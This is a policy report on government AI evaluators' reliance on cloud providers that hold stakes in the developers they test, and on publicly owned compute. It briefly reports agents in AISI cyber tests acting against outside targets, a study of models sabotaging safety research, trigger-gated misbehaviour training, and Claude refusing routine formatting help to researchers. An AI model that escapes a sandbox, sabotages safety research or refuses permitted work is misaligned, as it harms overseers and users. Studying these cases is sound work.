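# Public compute and government AI evaluators' dependence on cloud providers tied to AI developers

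## How government evaluators, cloud providers and AI developers are connected

Government AI evaluators are state bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for weak safeguards against misuse. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The models are trained by developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AISI does not claim that its tests can certify a model as safe. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* bases much of the case for outside testing on "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", which allow a government to check a company's claims about its own product.

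Testing takes compute, meaning the processors, storage and networks on which AI models run. Most of the compute for rent belongs to the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The parent company of each has invested in at least one developer whose models the institutes test, and Google is also a developer itself. The British and American governments have paid for public compute, which is capacity that the state allocates, such as the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and the US National AI Research Resource. Evaluators could run their tests there, but the benefit would depend on whose machines each part of a test needs.

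### The parts of a test

AISI extensively uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which an AI agent has to find a string of text, the flag, in a target computer system. The evaluator's control program reads the task from a file and sends it to the model as a prompt. AISI wrote its own control program, an open-source framework called Inspect. The model then generates a reply. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. If the reply contains a command, such as one to scan a network, the control program passes it to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that holds the target and should keep the agent away from everything else. The control program sends the output back to the model in the next prompt, and the loop continues until the agent finds the flag or reaches its step limit.

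A grader then scores the attempt. If the answer is a flag, the grader only has to compare two strings. For an open-ended question, AISI has another language model mark the answer against a rubric written by domain experts, and calibrates that model's marks against scores from human experts. The control program logs the prompts, commands, replies and scores throughout.

Whether a model is closed or open-weight affects whose hardware runs it during an evaluation. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the trained parameters) on machines it controls and lets outsiders send prompts through an interface. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The table below shows the usual arrangement, based on how the software works, though individual institutes may differ.

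| Part of the test | Closed model, through the developer's interface | Open-weight model, run by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The developer's machines, often inside a cloud company's data centre | The evaluator's own or rented AI processors |
| Sandbox | The evaluator's own or rented machines, mostly ordinary processors | The same |
| Grader | A script on the evaluator's machine, a person, or a second model that may sit with another developer | The same, though an open-weight grader can share the evaluator's AI processors |
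| Test questions | The evaluator's storage, with the text of each question passing to the developer | The evaluator's own or rented storage |
| Logs | The evaluator's storage, plus any copy the developer keeps | The evaluator's own or rented storage |

Inference on a closed model usually involves a second company that supplies the developer with computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Amazon and Google are among its main suppliers, so an official who sends a prompt to Claude is quite likely to be using one of their data centres, whatever machine the prompt came from.

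Government evaluators have difficulty keeping their test questions private. A question becomes much less useful once a developer can train a model on it, but an evaluator cannot put it to a closed model without sending it to the developer's machines. The evaluator can ask the developer not to keep the question, but then has to trust that the developer complies. Grading can expose the questions to a second developer as well. If an evaluator uses Claude to grade the answers of one of OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic receives both the questions and the answers. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on machines it controls without sending the questions to any developer, but if it rents those machines, the questions are stored on the cloud company's disks.

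Discussions of AI compute tend to leave out the sandbox because it needs few AI processors, but it can still be a large part of the work. A test on a simulated company network may need many virtual machines for each attempt, with many attempts running in parallel. The sandbox also holds attack code and mock targets that an institute has good reason to keep private.

Besides running tests, evaluators can use compute to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a specific set of tasks. AISI lists fine-tuning among its methods for finding out what a model can do at its best. An evaluator can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own processors, but will need more of them than for inference. If the model is closed, the developer has to offer fine-tuning as a service and run it.

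Evaluators can also use open-weight models without running them in-house. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) described Bedrock, the AWS service that sells inference, as offering both frontier and open-weight models. An evaluator that uses an open-weight model through Bedrock doesn't have to run it, but depends on a hyperscaler for inference.

### Four ways to obtain compute

An institute has four ways to get computers for its own share of the test. One is ownership, where the state, or a public university on its behalf, buys and houses the hardware and employs people to run it. The owner decides who can use the machines and whose jobs run first, but also pays for them when they are idle.

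An institute that rents computing power commercially signs a contract instead of buying hardware. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) uses the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can take up and release with little effort. Customers can pay as they go or commit to a level of spending in return for a discount. Because the discounts are private, two customers may pay quite different prices for the same machine. Customers also rent the services that support an AI workload, which the Atlantic Council (2026) lists as allocation of processing power, storage for weights and outputs, logging, and control over who may use what. An institute that rents all of these from one company keeps its sandboxes, question bank, logs and list of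 authorised staff with that company.

Cloud companies also donate credits, which let the recipient use a set amount of the donor's services, and only the donor's, without paying. The National AI Research Resource relies partly on company donations, which may suit a university laboratory. For an evaluator, credits are probably the most awkward of the four arrangements, because the donor can decline to renew them without giving a reason, and an institute that uses them to test a model in which the donor has invested has an obvious conflict of interest.

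A broker holds accounts with several clouds and resells their capacity under a single contract. The institute deals with the broker, but its work still runs in an AWS, Azure or Google data centre. A broker can make it easier for the institute to move between clouds, which reduces its dependence on any one of them. However, Ramzanali points out that large datasets take a long time to move, that cloud companies charge fees for moving data out, and that multi-cloud arrangements cover many core services but are "far from comprehensive". An institute that has built its sandboxes from one cloud's own products cannot simply move them to another.

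### Why the landlord may not be neutral

Renting compute raises questions mainly because the cloud companies have an interest in how the tests come out. Ramzanali describes the hyperscalers' parent companies as supplying their own cloud customers while also buying from them, competing with them and investing in them. Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 provided figures on such relationships.

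Amazon will own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's stock market listing, according to figures from the company's amended filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's share would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its notes (loans it can exchange for shares). Both companies gain when Anthropic does well, but neither holding carries votes, and the founders keep control.

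Anthropic in turn pays cloud providers for compute. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion in non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments, and early in 2026 its long-term commitments passed $417 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). By the time Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, those commitments had reached nearly $900 billion, with partners including Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

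The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers. Sales through Amazon and Google made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, and Reuters calculated that the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar. A test result bad enough to hold back a Claude model would therefore cost Amazon money as an investor in Anthropic, as its cloud provider and as a reseller of Claude.

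Anthropic, itself a customer of the cloud companies, has warned investors that its reliance on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute". It added that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could affect how much compute they allot to it. A government institute with a far smaller account than Anthropic's also has reason to worry that cloud providers might favour their own interests.

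Microsoft's largest tie is to OpenAI. After OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27%, worth $135 billion, and kept commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). The stake had fallen to 24% by September 2026. In the quarter to 30 September, Microsoft earned $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI, nearly 11% of its total, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which cites a regulatory filing of 28 October.

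The old pairings of Microsoft with OpenAI, and of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, have become less exclusive. Amazon's Bedrock now sells OpenAI's GPT-6 models beside Claude. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure services. These sums come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a vendor's compilation of Anthropic's announcements, though Reuters independently mentions a cloud deal with Microsoft that month. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google bought more shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing. Anthropic has also committed tens of billions of dollars to Nvidia's chips, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

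| Supplier and developer | Stake or investment | Compute contract | Resale of models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7%, non-voting (November 2026) | Part of nearly $900 billion owed to several partners (November 2026) | Claude, on Bedrock | Asianet Newsable; The Korea Times; Amazon |
| Amazon and OpenAI | – | New AWS agreement, no sum announced (third quarter 2026) | GPT-6 models, on Bedrock | Amazon |
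| Google and Anthropic | 13.7%, non-voting (November 2026) | Part of the same commitments (November 2026) | Claude, on Google Cloud | Asianet Newsable; The Korea Times; Reuters |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 24% (September 2026) | A further $250 billion of Azure services (October 2025) | Commercial rights through 2032 | Infobae; Associated Press |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion (November 2025), and shares in the private sale (November 2026) | $30 billion of Azure services (November 2025) | Claude, on Microsoft's cloud | AllMind; The Korea Times; Reuters |
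| Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $10 billion (November 2025), and shares in the private sale (November 2026) | Tens of billions of dollars for chips (November 2026) | – | AllMind; The Korea Times; Mint |

A dash or a missing pair means that there is no confirmed entry, but the companies may still have dealings. For example, OpenAI announced in 2025 that Oracle would develop data-centre capacity for it and that Nvidia intended to invest in it. xAI, the third large independent developer and the maker of the Grok models, has a different kind of tie. SpaceX owns it, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and both companies now sell cloud services.

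### How far an evaluator could shop around

AWS had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%, according to the Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share was 61% of a market worth $167.7 billion that quarter, a little less than the two-thirds that Ramzanali gave in 2025 and close to the 63% he gives for the three largest US passenger airlines. The 61% covers all cloud services, of which AI accounts for about a third. Ramzanali says the three companies operate about six in ten AI data centres worldwide.

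The hyperscalers' share is slowly declining, but some of it has gone to AI developers, so the decline does not necessarily help an institute looking for a provider with no stake in them. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that Anthropic (2%) and SpaceX with xAI (3%) have entered Synergy's list of the ten largest providers. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) had already counted OpenAI among the fastest-growing second-tier providers. An institute that left AWS, a shareholder in a developer, for one of these companies would then depend directly on a developer.

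That leaves Oracle, at 4%, and the "neoclouds", younger companies such as CoreWeave (2%) that specialise in AI processors. Some may have weaker ties to the developers under test, though an institute would have to check each one's customers and investors. The Atlantic Council warns that newer AI-focused providers may lack the mature security operations of established ones. For an institute that stores attack code and secret test questions, weaker security could be a worse risk than a conflict of interest.

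### Dependence and influence

An institute depends on a supplier for part of a test if losing the supplier would stop or seriously delay that part and no substitute could be ready in time. The time available is often short. AISI plans for its lightest tier of automated tests to take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. A cloud company that needs three months to sign a contract and clear security checks could not replace a supplier on that schedule, so an institute can depend on one supplier even when the market has many.

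Influence is something more. A supplier influences an evaluation if its conduct, or the institute's expectation of its conduct, changes what the institute tests, when it tests, what result it gets or what it publishes. That takes a motive and a means. An electricity company could stop every test in the building but has no reason to care how Claude performs. A pension fund with shares in a developer may care a good deal, and has no way to touch the test. A cloud company that rents machines to the institute and owns part of the developer may have both. (The means, what a provider can see, refuse or switch off, need separate treatment.)

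The evidence that cloud providers have a motive to influence evaluations is good but limited, and they would not always benefit from lenient ones. Amazon gains from a favorable evaluation of Claude, but it also sells GPT-6, so it might keep some of the customers Claude lost. Google owns a seventh of Anthropic and competes with it, so it might prefer either a lenient or a harsh test of Claude, though it would surely prefer a lenient test of its own Gemini models. These mixed interests make any bias harder to correct for, because an institute could not simply assume that its cloud provider wants every model to do well.

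AWS takes in revenue at a rate of $184 billion a year, so an evaluator's account is too small for Amazon to court the institute's business. The account is also hardly worth a scandal that might endanger much larger government contracts. None of the filings and reports above describes a cloud company acting against a government test for commercial reasons.

AISI values outside evaluation because it removes "real or perceived" conflicts of interest. A perceived conflict doesn't require proof of interference. It requires only that the cloud provider owns shares in a developer and rents compute to the evaluator, and anyone can look up both facts. An institute could therefore lose credibility even if its cloud provider did nothing wrong.

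Whether public compute would help with a given part of the test depends on whether a company with a financial interest in the result can see, slow down or stop that part, and whether using a publicly owned machine would prevent this. For an open-weight model, the whole test could in principle move to such a machine. For a closed model, the sandbox, the logs and perhaps the grader could move, but inference would stay with the developer and its cloud suppliers unless the developer allowed the weights to be moved too.

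## What the UK and US institutes run their tests on

How much of a test an institute could move to public machines depends partly on where it runs the test now. On its website, the AI Security Institute says only that its staff have "substantial funding and computing resources". But its job advertisements and research papers, along with technical documents about the Isambard-AI supercomputer, suggest that AISI builds its everyday platform on AWS and also has a share of Isambard-AI, to which it has given outside researchers access. CAISI has described how it hosted one large open-weight model in 2026 but did not name the company that supplied the machines.

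### AISI's platform on AWS

The most detailed evidence is the AI Security Institute's advertisement for a senior post, *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*, which was at least six months old in August 2026. AISI wanted someone to design secure ways of training, fine-tuning and running models on AWS. It named services such as EKS and ECS, which run packaged software across many machines, and SageMaker, which trains and hosts models. The engineer would also set up custody of model weights by encrypting the files, limiting access to them and keeping logs that reveal tampering, and would manage AISI's GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), including quotas and the separation of users' work.

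AISI evidently planned to run models itself on Amazon's processors, since only sending prompts to closed models would take few GPUs and would not require storing weights. It did not say whose weights it expected to hold. The phrase "high-capability model weights" could refer to open-weight models or AISI's own fine-tuned versions of them, so it does not show that any developer has given AISI the weights of a closed model. AISI also wanted the recruit to secure its use of other companies' model APIs, for example by managing the access keys and limiting which outside addresses its machines could contact. The same platform therefore seems to serve tests of both closed and open-weight models.

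*Software Engineer*, another job advertisement from the AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions a "model hosting platform" on which AISI's Core Technology team runs open-weight models for evaluations and for studies with human participants. AISI asks applicants for experience with "AWS or other cloud providers" and lists Azure among the desirable skills, but does not say where the platform runs. The platform could run on AWS, Isambard-AI or both.

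Job advertisements are good evidence of the tools a recruit will use, because AISI would have no reason to hire AWS specialists to work on another system. They are weaker evidence of what AISI has already built. In the security advertisement, AISI described its cloud environment as "largely greenfield", meaning its engineers were starting almost from scratch. Custody of model weights was a task for the new recruit, so AISI may not have had full controls in place yet. Advertisements also cannot show how much of AISI's work runs on AWS, what AISI pays for it, or which other machines it uses.

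The AI Security Institute (AISI) was still seeking engineers with AWS skills well into 2026. It listed "Cloud fundamentals (AWS)" among the key competencies for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a post with a July deadline. In October it advertised for a *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* with experience of AWS, Kubernetes (software that manages programs across many machines) and Slurm or something similar. Slurm queues jobs on a shared cluster, and the Isambard-AI supercomputer uses it. The team that tests chemical and biological risks might therefore work on Isambard-AI, but engineers can also install Slurm on rented machines.

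AISI could probably move this platform to another provider, but not quickly. Kubernetes runs on any large cloud, but SageMaker and ECS are Amazon's own products, and engineers would have to rewrite whatever they had built on them. The move would almost certainly take longer than the week or two that AISI allows for its lightest tests. AISI therefore depends on Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic, for whatever testing it runs on AWS.

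AISI's sandboxes probably run on AWS as well, although AISI has not said so. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers cyber tests in July 2026, in which seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI ran them all in what it calls its research environment and used virtual machines to separate the agents from the rest of its infrastructure. After finding that some agents had acted against outside targets, it ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. This shows that AISI has day-to-day control of its sandboxes, but not that it owns the hardware, because an AWS customer can shut down a virtual machine as easily as the owner of a supercomputer can.

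Some of AISI's tests of closed models need very little hardware. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether three versions of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5, all closed models, would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The paper does not name the machines used. A copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the tests, playing the human user and making up the result of each command that the tested model issued. Because the commands never ran on a real computer, the study needed little sandboxing. It also needed no GPUs at AISI, unless they ran the grader, which the paper does not identify. Moving AISI's side of the study from AWS to Isambard-AI would have changed almost nothing. Anthropic would still have supplied most of the inference, and it would still have received GPT-5's half of the conversation because Claude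 produced the other half.

The study also shows how depending on a developer can hinder the work. For one comparison, Souly and colleagues used the released version of Claude Opus 4.5 instead of the pre-release version "due to availability issues". AISI staff also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in their everyday work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help with their research. In one case, it refused to format text describing the test scenarios. An open-weight model on AISI's own processors might also refuse, but AISI could fine-tune it without asking anyone.

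### Isambard-AI and AISI's share of it

The British government paid for Isambard-AI, and the University of Bristol runs it. Ministers promised £225 million for the machine in a November 2023 press release, *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*. This was part of £300 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national programme of public AI compute, which also includes machines in Cambridge. The money came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology through two public research funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Science and Technology Facilities Council, according to the acknowledgements in *Placing the Control Plane* (2026), a paper by researchers who used the machine.

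The legal owner of the hardware is less clear. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* names the department as funder and the university's supercomputing centre as the body that delivered the machine, but does not name an owner. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, an April 2024 slide presentation by Williams and Alam, lists the obligations attached to the Isambard-AI grant. Universities normally keep the equipment they buy with research grants, so Bristol is probably the owner. This hardly matters for an evaluator, because a public university controls the hardware either way.

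Even so, the design Williams and Alam describe for Isambard-AI relied partly on Amazon. It kept administrators' accounts inside AWS, so administrators had to sign in through an Amazon service to reach the machine. The team was still configuring the system at the time and may have changed this since.

Published figures for Isambard-AI's size differ mostly because some are rounded. In 2023 the government announced 5,000 AI chips from Nvidia. The finished machine has 5,448, according to the University of Bristol, in 1,362 nodes (separate computers on a shared fast network) with four chips each. The technical paper *Isambard-AI* (2024) gives the same total, with 168 chips in phase 1 and 5,280 in phase 2. Some writers call the chips GPUs and others call them superchips, but the count is the same because each of Nvidia's GH200 superchips joins one GPU to one ordinary processor.

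AISI's claim on Isambard-AI predates the machine. In the November 2023 press release, the UK government promised "priority access" to the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner. The Taskforce had helped the department and the university set up the project, according to its chair, Hogarth, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. The government said only that the computers would support the work of the new AI Safety Institute.

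Five months later, Williams and Alam included an "AI safety institute" entry in their diagram of how the machine's capacity would be divided, beside the funders' allocation schemes and the university's own share, but gave no size for it. They noted that UKRI would manage access and have "discretion as to use and prioritisation". If that discretion extends to AISI's share, then AISI's priority depends on another public body. UKRI has no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, so it has no obvious reason to care how a test comes out, but it has other users to serve. Start-ups in the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme get dedicated access to Isambard-AI, and the university says that AIRR allocates time according to merit, impact and national priorities. The university's account of who uses the machine does not mention AISI.

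Isambard-AI had little computing capacity to share during AISI's first two years. The University of Bristol let early users onto phase 1 in 2024, and the full machine took its first real users in August 2025. In the first part of 2025, almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour is one GPU-hour) on phase 1, according to the university's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* (2025). The full machine could supply that much in less than a day. Some of the projects were on AI safety, but the university did not say whether AISI ran any of them. AISI was testing models throughout this period and could hardly have waited for the supercomputer, which may be why it built on AWS.

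The clearest record of AISI's access to the Isambard-AI cluster dates from September 2026, when O'Brien, Young and colleagues thanked AISI for access to it in the acknowledgements of *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Five of the seven authors work at Geodesic Research, one at OpenAI and one at AISI. They tested whether extra training could teach a model to confine bad behaviour to conversations that contain a special marker word. For the main experiment, they retrained all 120 billion parameters of an open-weight Nvidia model on 600 million tokens (fragments of words), then fine-tuned it on examples of dangerous advice. They measured the resulting misbehaviour partly with six sets of tests run on AISI's Inspect framework.

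AISI therefore has enough computing time on Isambard-AI to give some to others. If the experiments ran there, which seems likely, the machine can also handle fine-tuning and testing of a large open-weight model similar to an evaluator's work. But a mostly outside team did this research, and AISI has not said that it ran any of the government tests described above on Isambard-AI.

Some of AISI's work may be too sensitive for the Isambard systems. They are covered only by Official, the lowest of the British government's three security classifications, according to *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024). AISI requires security clearance for its chemical and biological engineering post, and that team would have to do any work above Official elsewhere.

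### Cloud credits in the Alignment Project

AISI also distributes compute that a cloud company has donated. Its Alignment Project pays for outside research on how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. When the project launched in July 2025, it had a fund of over £15 million and offered researchers up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services (AWS) credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AWS and Anthropic were among the backers.

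OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI says on its website *The Alignment Project* that it can offer researchers cloud credits and API credits, which pay for prompts to a company's models. Applications have closed, and AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

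None of this pays for AISI's own tests. If every company withdrew, AISI would have less to give outside researchers but could keep testing models as before, so it does not depend on the donors in the way it depends on AWS. The arrangement still looks awkward, because OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund a programme led by the institute that tests their models, and so are Amazon and Microsoft, which hold large stakes in those two companies. A grant holder with AWS credits also has good reason to build experiments on AWS, which could make it harder for AISI to use that work on a public machine later. AISI could avoid this by offering more time on Isambard-AI, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues.

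### How CAISI hosts open-weight models

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI (2026) reported that it ran the model on Nvidia hardware, "cloud-based H200 and B200 GPUs", but did not name the cloud provider. "Cloud-based" probably does not mean a supercomputer at a Department of Energy laboratory, but it could mean donated capacity in the National AI Research Resource, so it is unclear whether CAISI paid for the machines.

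CAISI ran DeepSeek's model itself, which kept the test questions from DeepSeek. One of its nine benchmarks, PortBench, is an unpublished test of whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI also gave PortBench to three closed models for comparison, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably received the tasks.

An evaluator that hosts a model also has to show that it ran the model properly. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. A badly configured server could have lowered V4's scores and caused some of that difference. CAISI therefore used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and checked that it could reproduce the company's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The check makes a serious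 error less likely, but CAISI reports it only for that benchmark. Some of V4's shortfall against DeepSeek's figures was on agent tasks, which make different demands on a server.

CAISI also limited how many tokens a model could use on each agent task. It says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and gives differences in token budgets as one likely reason. The limits were the same for every model, so they should not have obviously favoured any of them. CAISI does not say that it set them because it was short of GPUs. Still, an institute with little compute would be under pressure to set lower limits, so a supplier that rationed its machines could affect the published scores without changing the tests.

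CAISI gave less detail about hardware in its accounts of earlier tests. In September 2025, its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which summarises tests of three older DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks but does not say where the models ran. CAISI's December 2025 account of its tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does not say either, and refers readers to the full DeepSeek report for its methods. It is reasonable to guess that CAISI used rented GPUs for these models too, but neither summary confirms it.

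It is even less clear where CAISI tests closed models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for CAISI to test their models before release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. The tests take place in classified environments, and CAISI will study versions of the models with weaker safeguards or none. Nextgov/FCW does not say who owns the computers in those environments. A company may own them even though the work is classified, since AWS, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services for classified US government work. Google and Microsoft are also developers under these agreements, so CAISI could in principle test a company's model in that company's own data centre. If the developers have instead put their model weights on government machines, CAISI already has a kind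 of independence that AISI has not claimed for any closed model.

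## The case for publicly owned compute

Supporters of public compute want evaluators to be able to test a model without relying on companies that would gain or lose from the result. Their case has four steps:

1. An evaluator should not need the goodwill of a company with a stake in the result.
2. Testing needs compute, and whoever supplies it can withhold it, raise its price or watch what the customer does with it.
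3. A state can own the compute that its evaluators need.
4. The state should therefore own it.

The steps come from several authors, most of whom were writing about university research or British industry rather than government testing.

AISI relies on goodwill for access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share one. They cite press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and that AISI regained access after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warns that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" cannot assume that any arrangement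 is permanent. Owning more computers would not have helped AISI get the models, though.

The evidence on the price and supply of rented compute is better. Rental prices for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months in 2026, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an opinion column by an employee of io.net, which sells computing power. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices and extended its minimum contract from one year to three. One start-up had already signed a contract for GPUs when its supplier made it wait three more months so that a larger customer, willing to pay triple, could go first. The supplier had nothing against the start-up, but an evaluator in the same position would have missed the release it wanted to test.

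The second step also draws on a shutdown in June 2026. Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from every customer, including those on AWS and other clouds, days after launching them, because a US export order barred foreign nationals from using them. Hazell (2026) wrote in *UK Sovereign AI*, "If you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch." Hazell works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion. His example shows how quickly customers can lose a rented service, but these customers lost access to models rather than computing power, and those with their own supercomputers lost access too.

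Britain has shown that a state can own a large AI machine. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes the first official evaluation of the AIRR, by the consultants London Economics. They called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and found that capacity had so far met demand, but that demand was starting to strain capacity as the Sovereign AI programme gave computing time to start-ups. That programme received requests for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to TechRadar's columnist. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would take about 17 months to supply that, even with no other users. An evaluator therefore needs a guaranteed share of a public machine as well as permission to use it.

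The fourth step does not follow from the other three alone, because a government could also protect its evaluators with better contracts or a second supplier. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, raised a similar question about whether academics would do better with money they could spend as they liked. They thought public provision might still make sense if universities found compute hard to buy, or if a central buyer could get it more cheaply. Neither reason concerns conflicts of interest, which are an evaluator's main reason to avoid renting.

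### Which kinds of public compute suit safety research

Public compute can take several forms, and the state owns the machines in only some of them. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares programmes in several countries and sorts them into four types. It draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, some of whom design or run public machines.

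| Family | Example | What it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose state supercomputers | US Department of Energy machines | Scientific research, smaller companies, critical uses such as military communications | Money may be spread too thinly across different types of compute |
| Direct provision of AI compute | The UK's AIRR and the US NAIRR | AI research, including safety research, and the domestic AI industry | May entrench monopolies unless the government also acts on the market |
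| Networks of smaller data centres | China's city-owned data centres | The domestic compute industry | Unproven at national scale |
| Vouchers or subsidies for commercial compute | The IndiaAI mission | AI companies, especially small ones, and scientific research | May simply subsidise the largest companies |

Davies and Vipra list AI safety research only under direct provision of AI compute, and they do not list government testing separately. They argue, however, that when universities cannot afford enough compute, researchers leave for industry, which weakens both independent research and third-party assessment of AI.

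For an evaluator, the AIRR and NAIRR differ more than the table shows. A public university controls Isambard-AI, whereas the NAIRR pilot combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in contributions from companies. Davies and Vipra found that most programmes are such hybrids, because companies have expertise and equipment that governments lack. They warn that hybrids can leave the public with less control. Vouchers offer even less control and don't reduce dependence on the companies that supply compute, because an evaluator with a voucher for AWS would still be an AWS customer.

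### Stanford's proposal for a research cloud

The NAIRR grew out of a proposal from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In 2019 its co-directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, called for a national research cloud that would give academics computing power and government data. Congress set up a task force to study the idea, and in 2021 a Stanford team published a detailed blueprint.

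The team worried most that companies were coming to control AI research. In *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill, four of its members argued that technology companies can direct and veto the research done inside them. They gave the example of Facebook, which had dismissed its own studies of Instagram's harm to teenage girls. They wrote that a public cloud would let more people "develop, interrogate, or audit AI systems".

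Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and their co-authors proposed that the government pay for credits on commercial clouds in the short term while building public machines for the long term. Ho, King and Wald explained the plan in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource* (2021). King said commercial clouds could expand quickly, while owning machines is generally cheaper if people use them almost continuously. Running both would also show the government what researchers needed before it committed to one.

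A temporary arrangement of this kind is riskier for an evaluator than for a university group. If the group moves to a public machine when its credits run out, it may lose a few months and few outsiders will notice, but an evaluator has to keep testing new models during the move. AISI will also find it harder to leave AWS the more it builds there in the meantime.

### Why the British government is expanding the AIRR

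The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS (a measure of calculations per second) by 2030. It said that researchers regularly requested more time than public machines could provide, and that most existing systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. It also called for "sovereign" infrastructure, which it said would protect sensitive data, let the state direct compute towards national priorities, and make the country less vulnerable to global instability and disrupted supply chains.

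The roadmap is one of the few documents to connect public compute directly with a government evaluator. Ministers guaranteed AISI dedicated access to the AIRR for testing models, attacking their safeguards and analysing risks, because AISI needs to "operate independently, flexibly, and at scale". They said AISI would decide how to use its share, but not how large the share would be. This control should make AISI less dependent on another public body's priorities than it was under the 2024 plans for Isambard-AI, which gave the research funder UKRI discretion over who used the machine.

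However, the government plans to include rented cloud capacity in the expanded AIRR alongside publicly owned supercomputers, and to consider letting private partners build and even operate some of the public systems. It expects the cloud to be especially useful for inference, which is most of what an evaluator uses AI processors for. Part of AISI's guaranteed share of public compute could therefore run in a hyperscaler's data centre.

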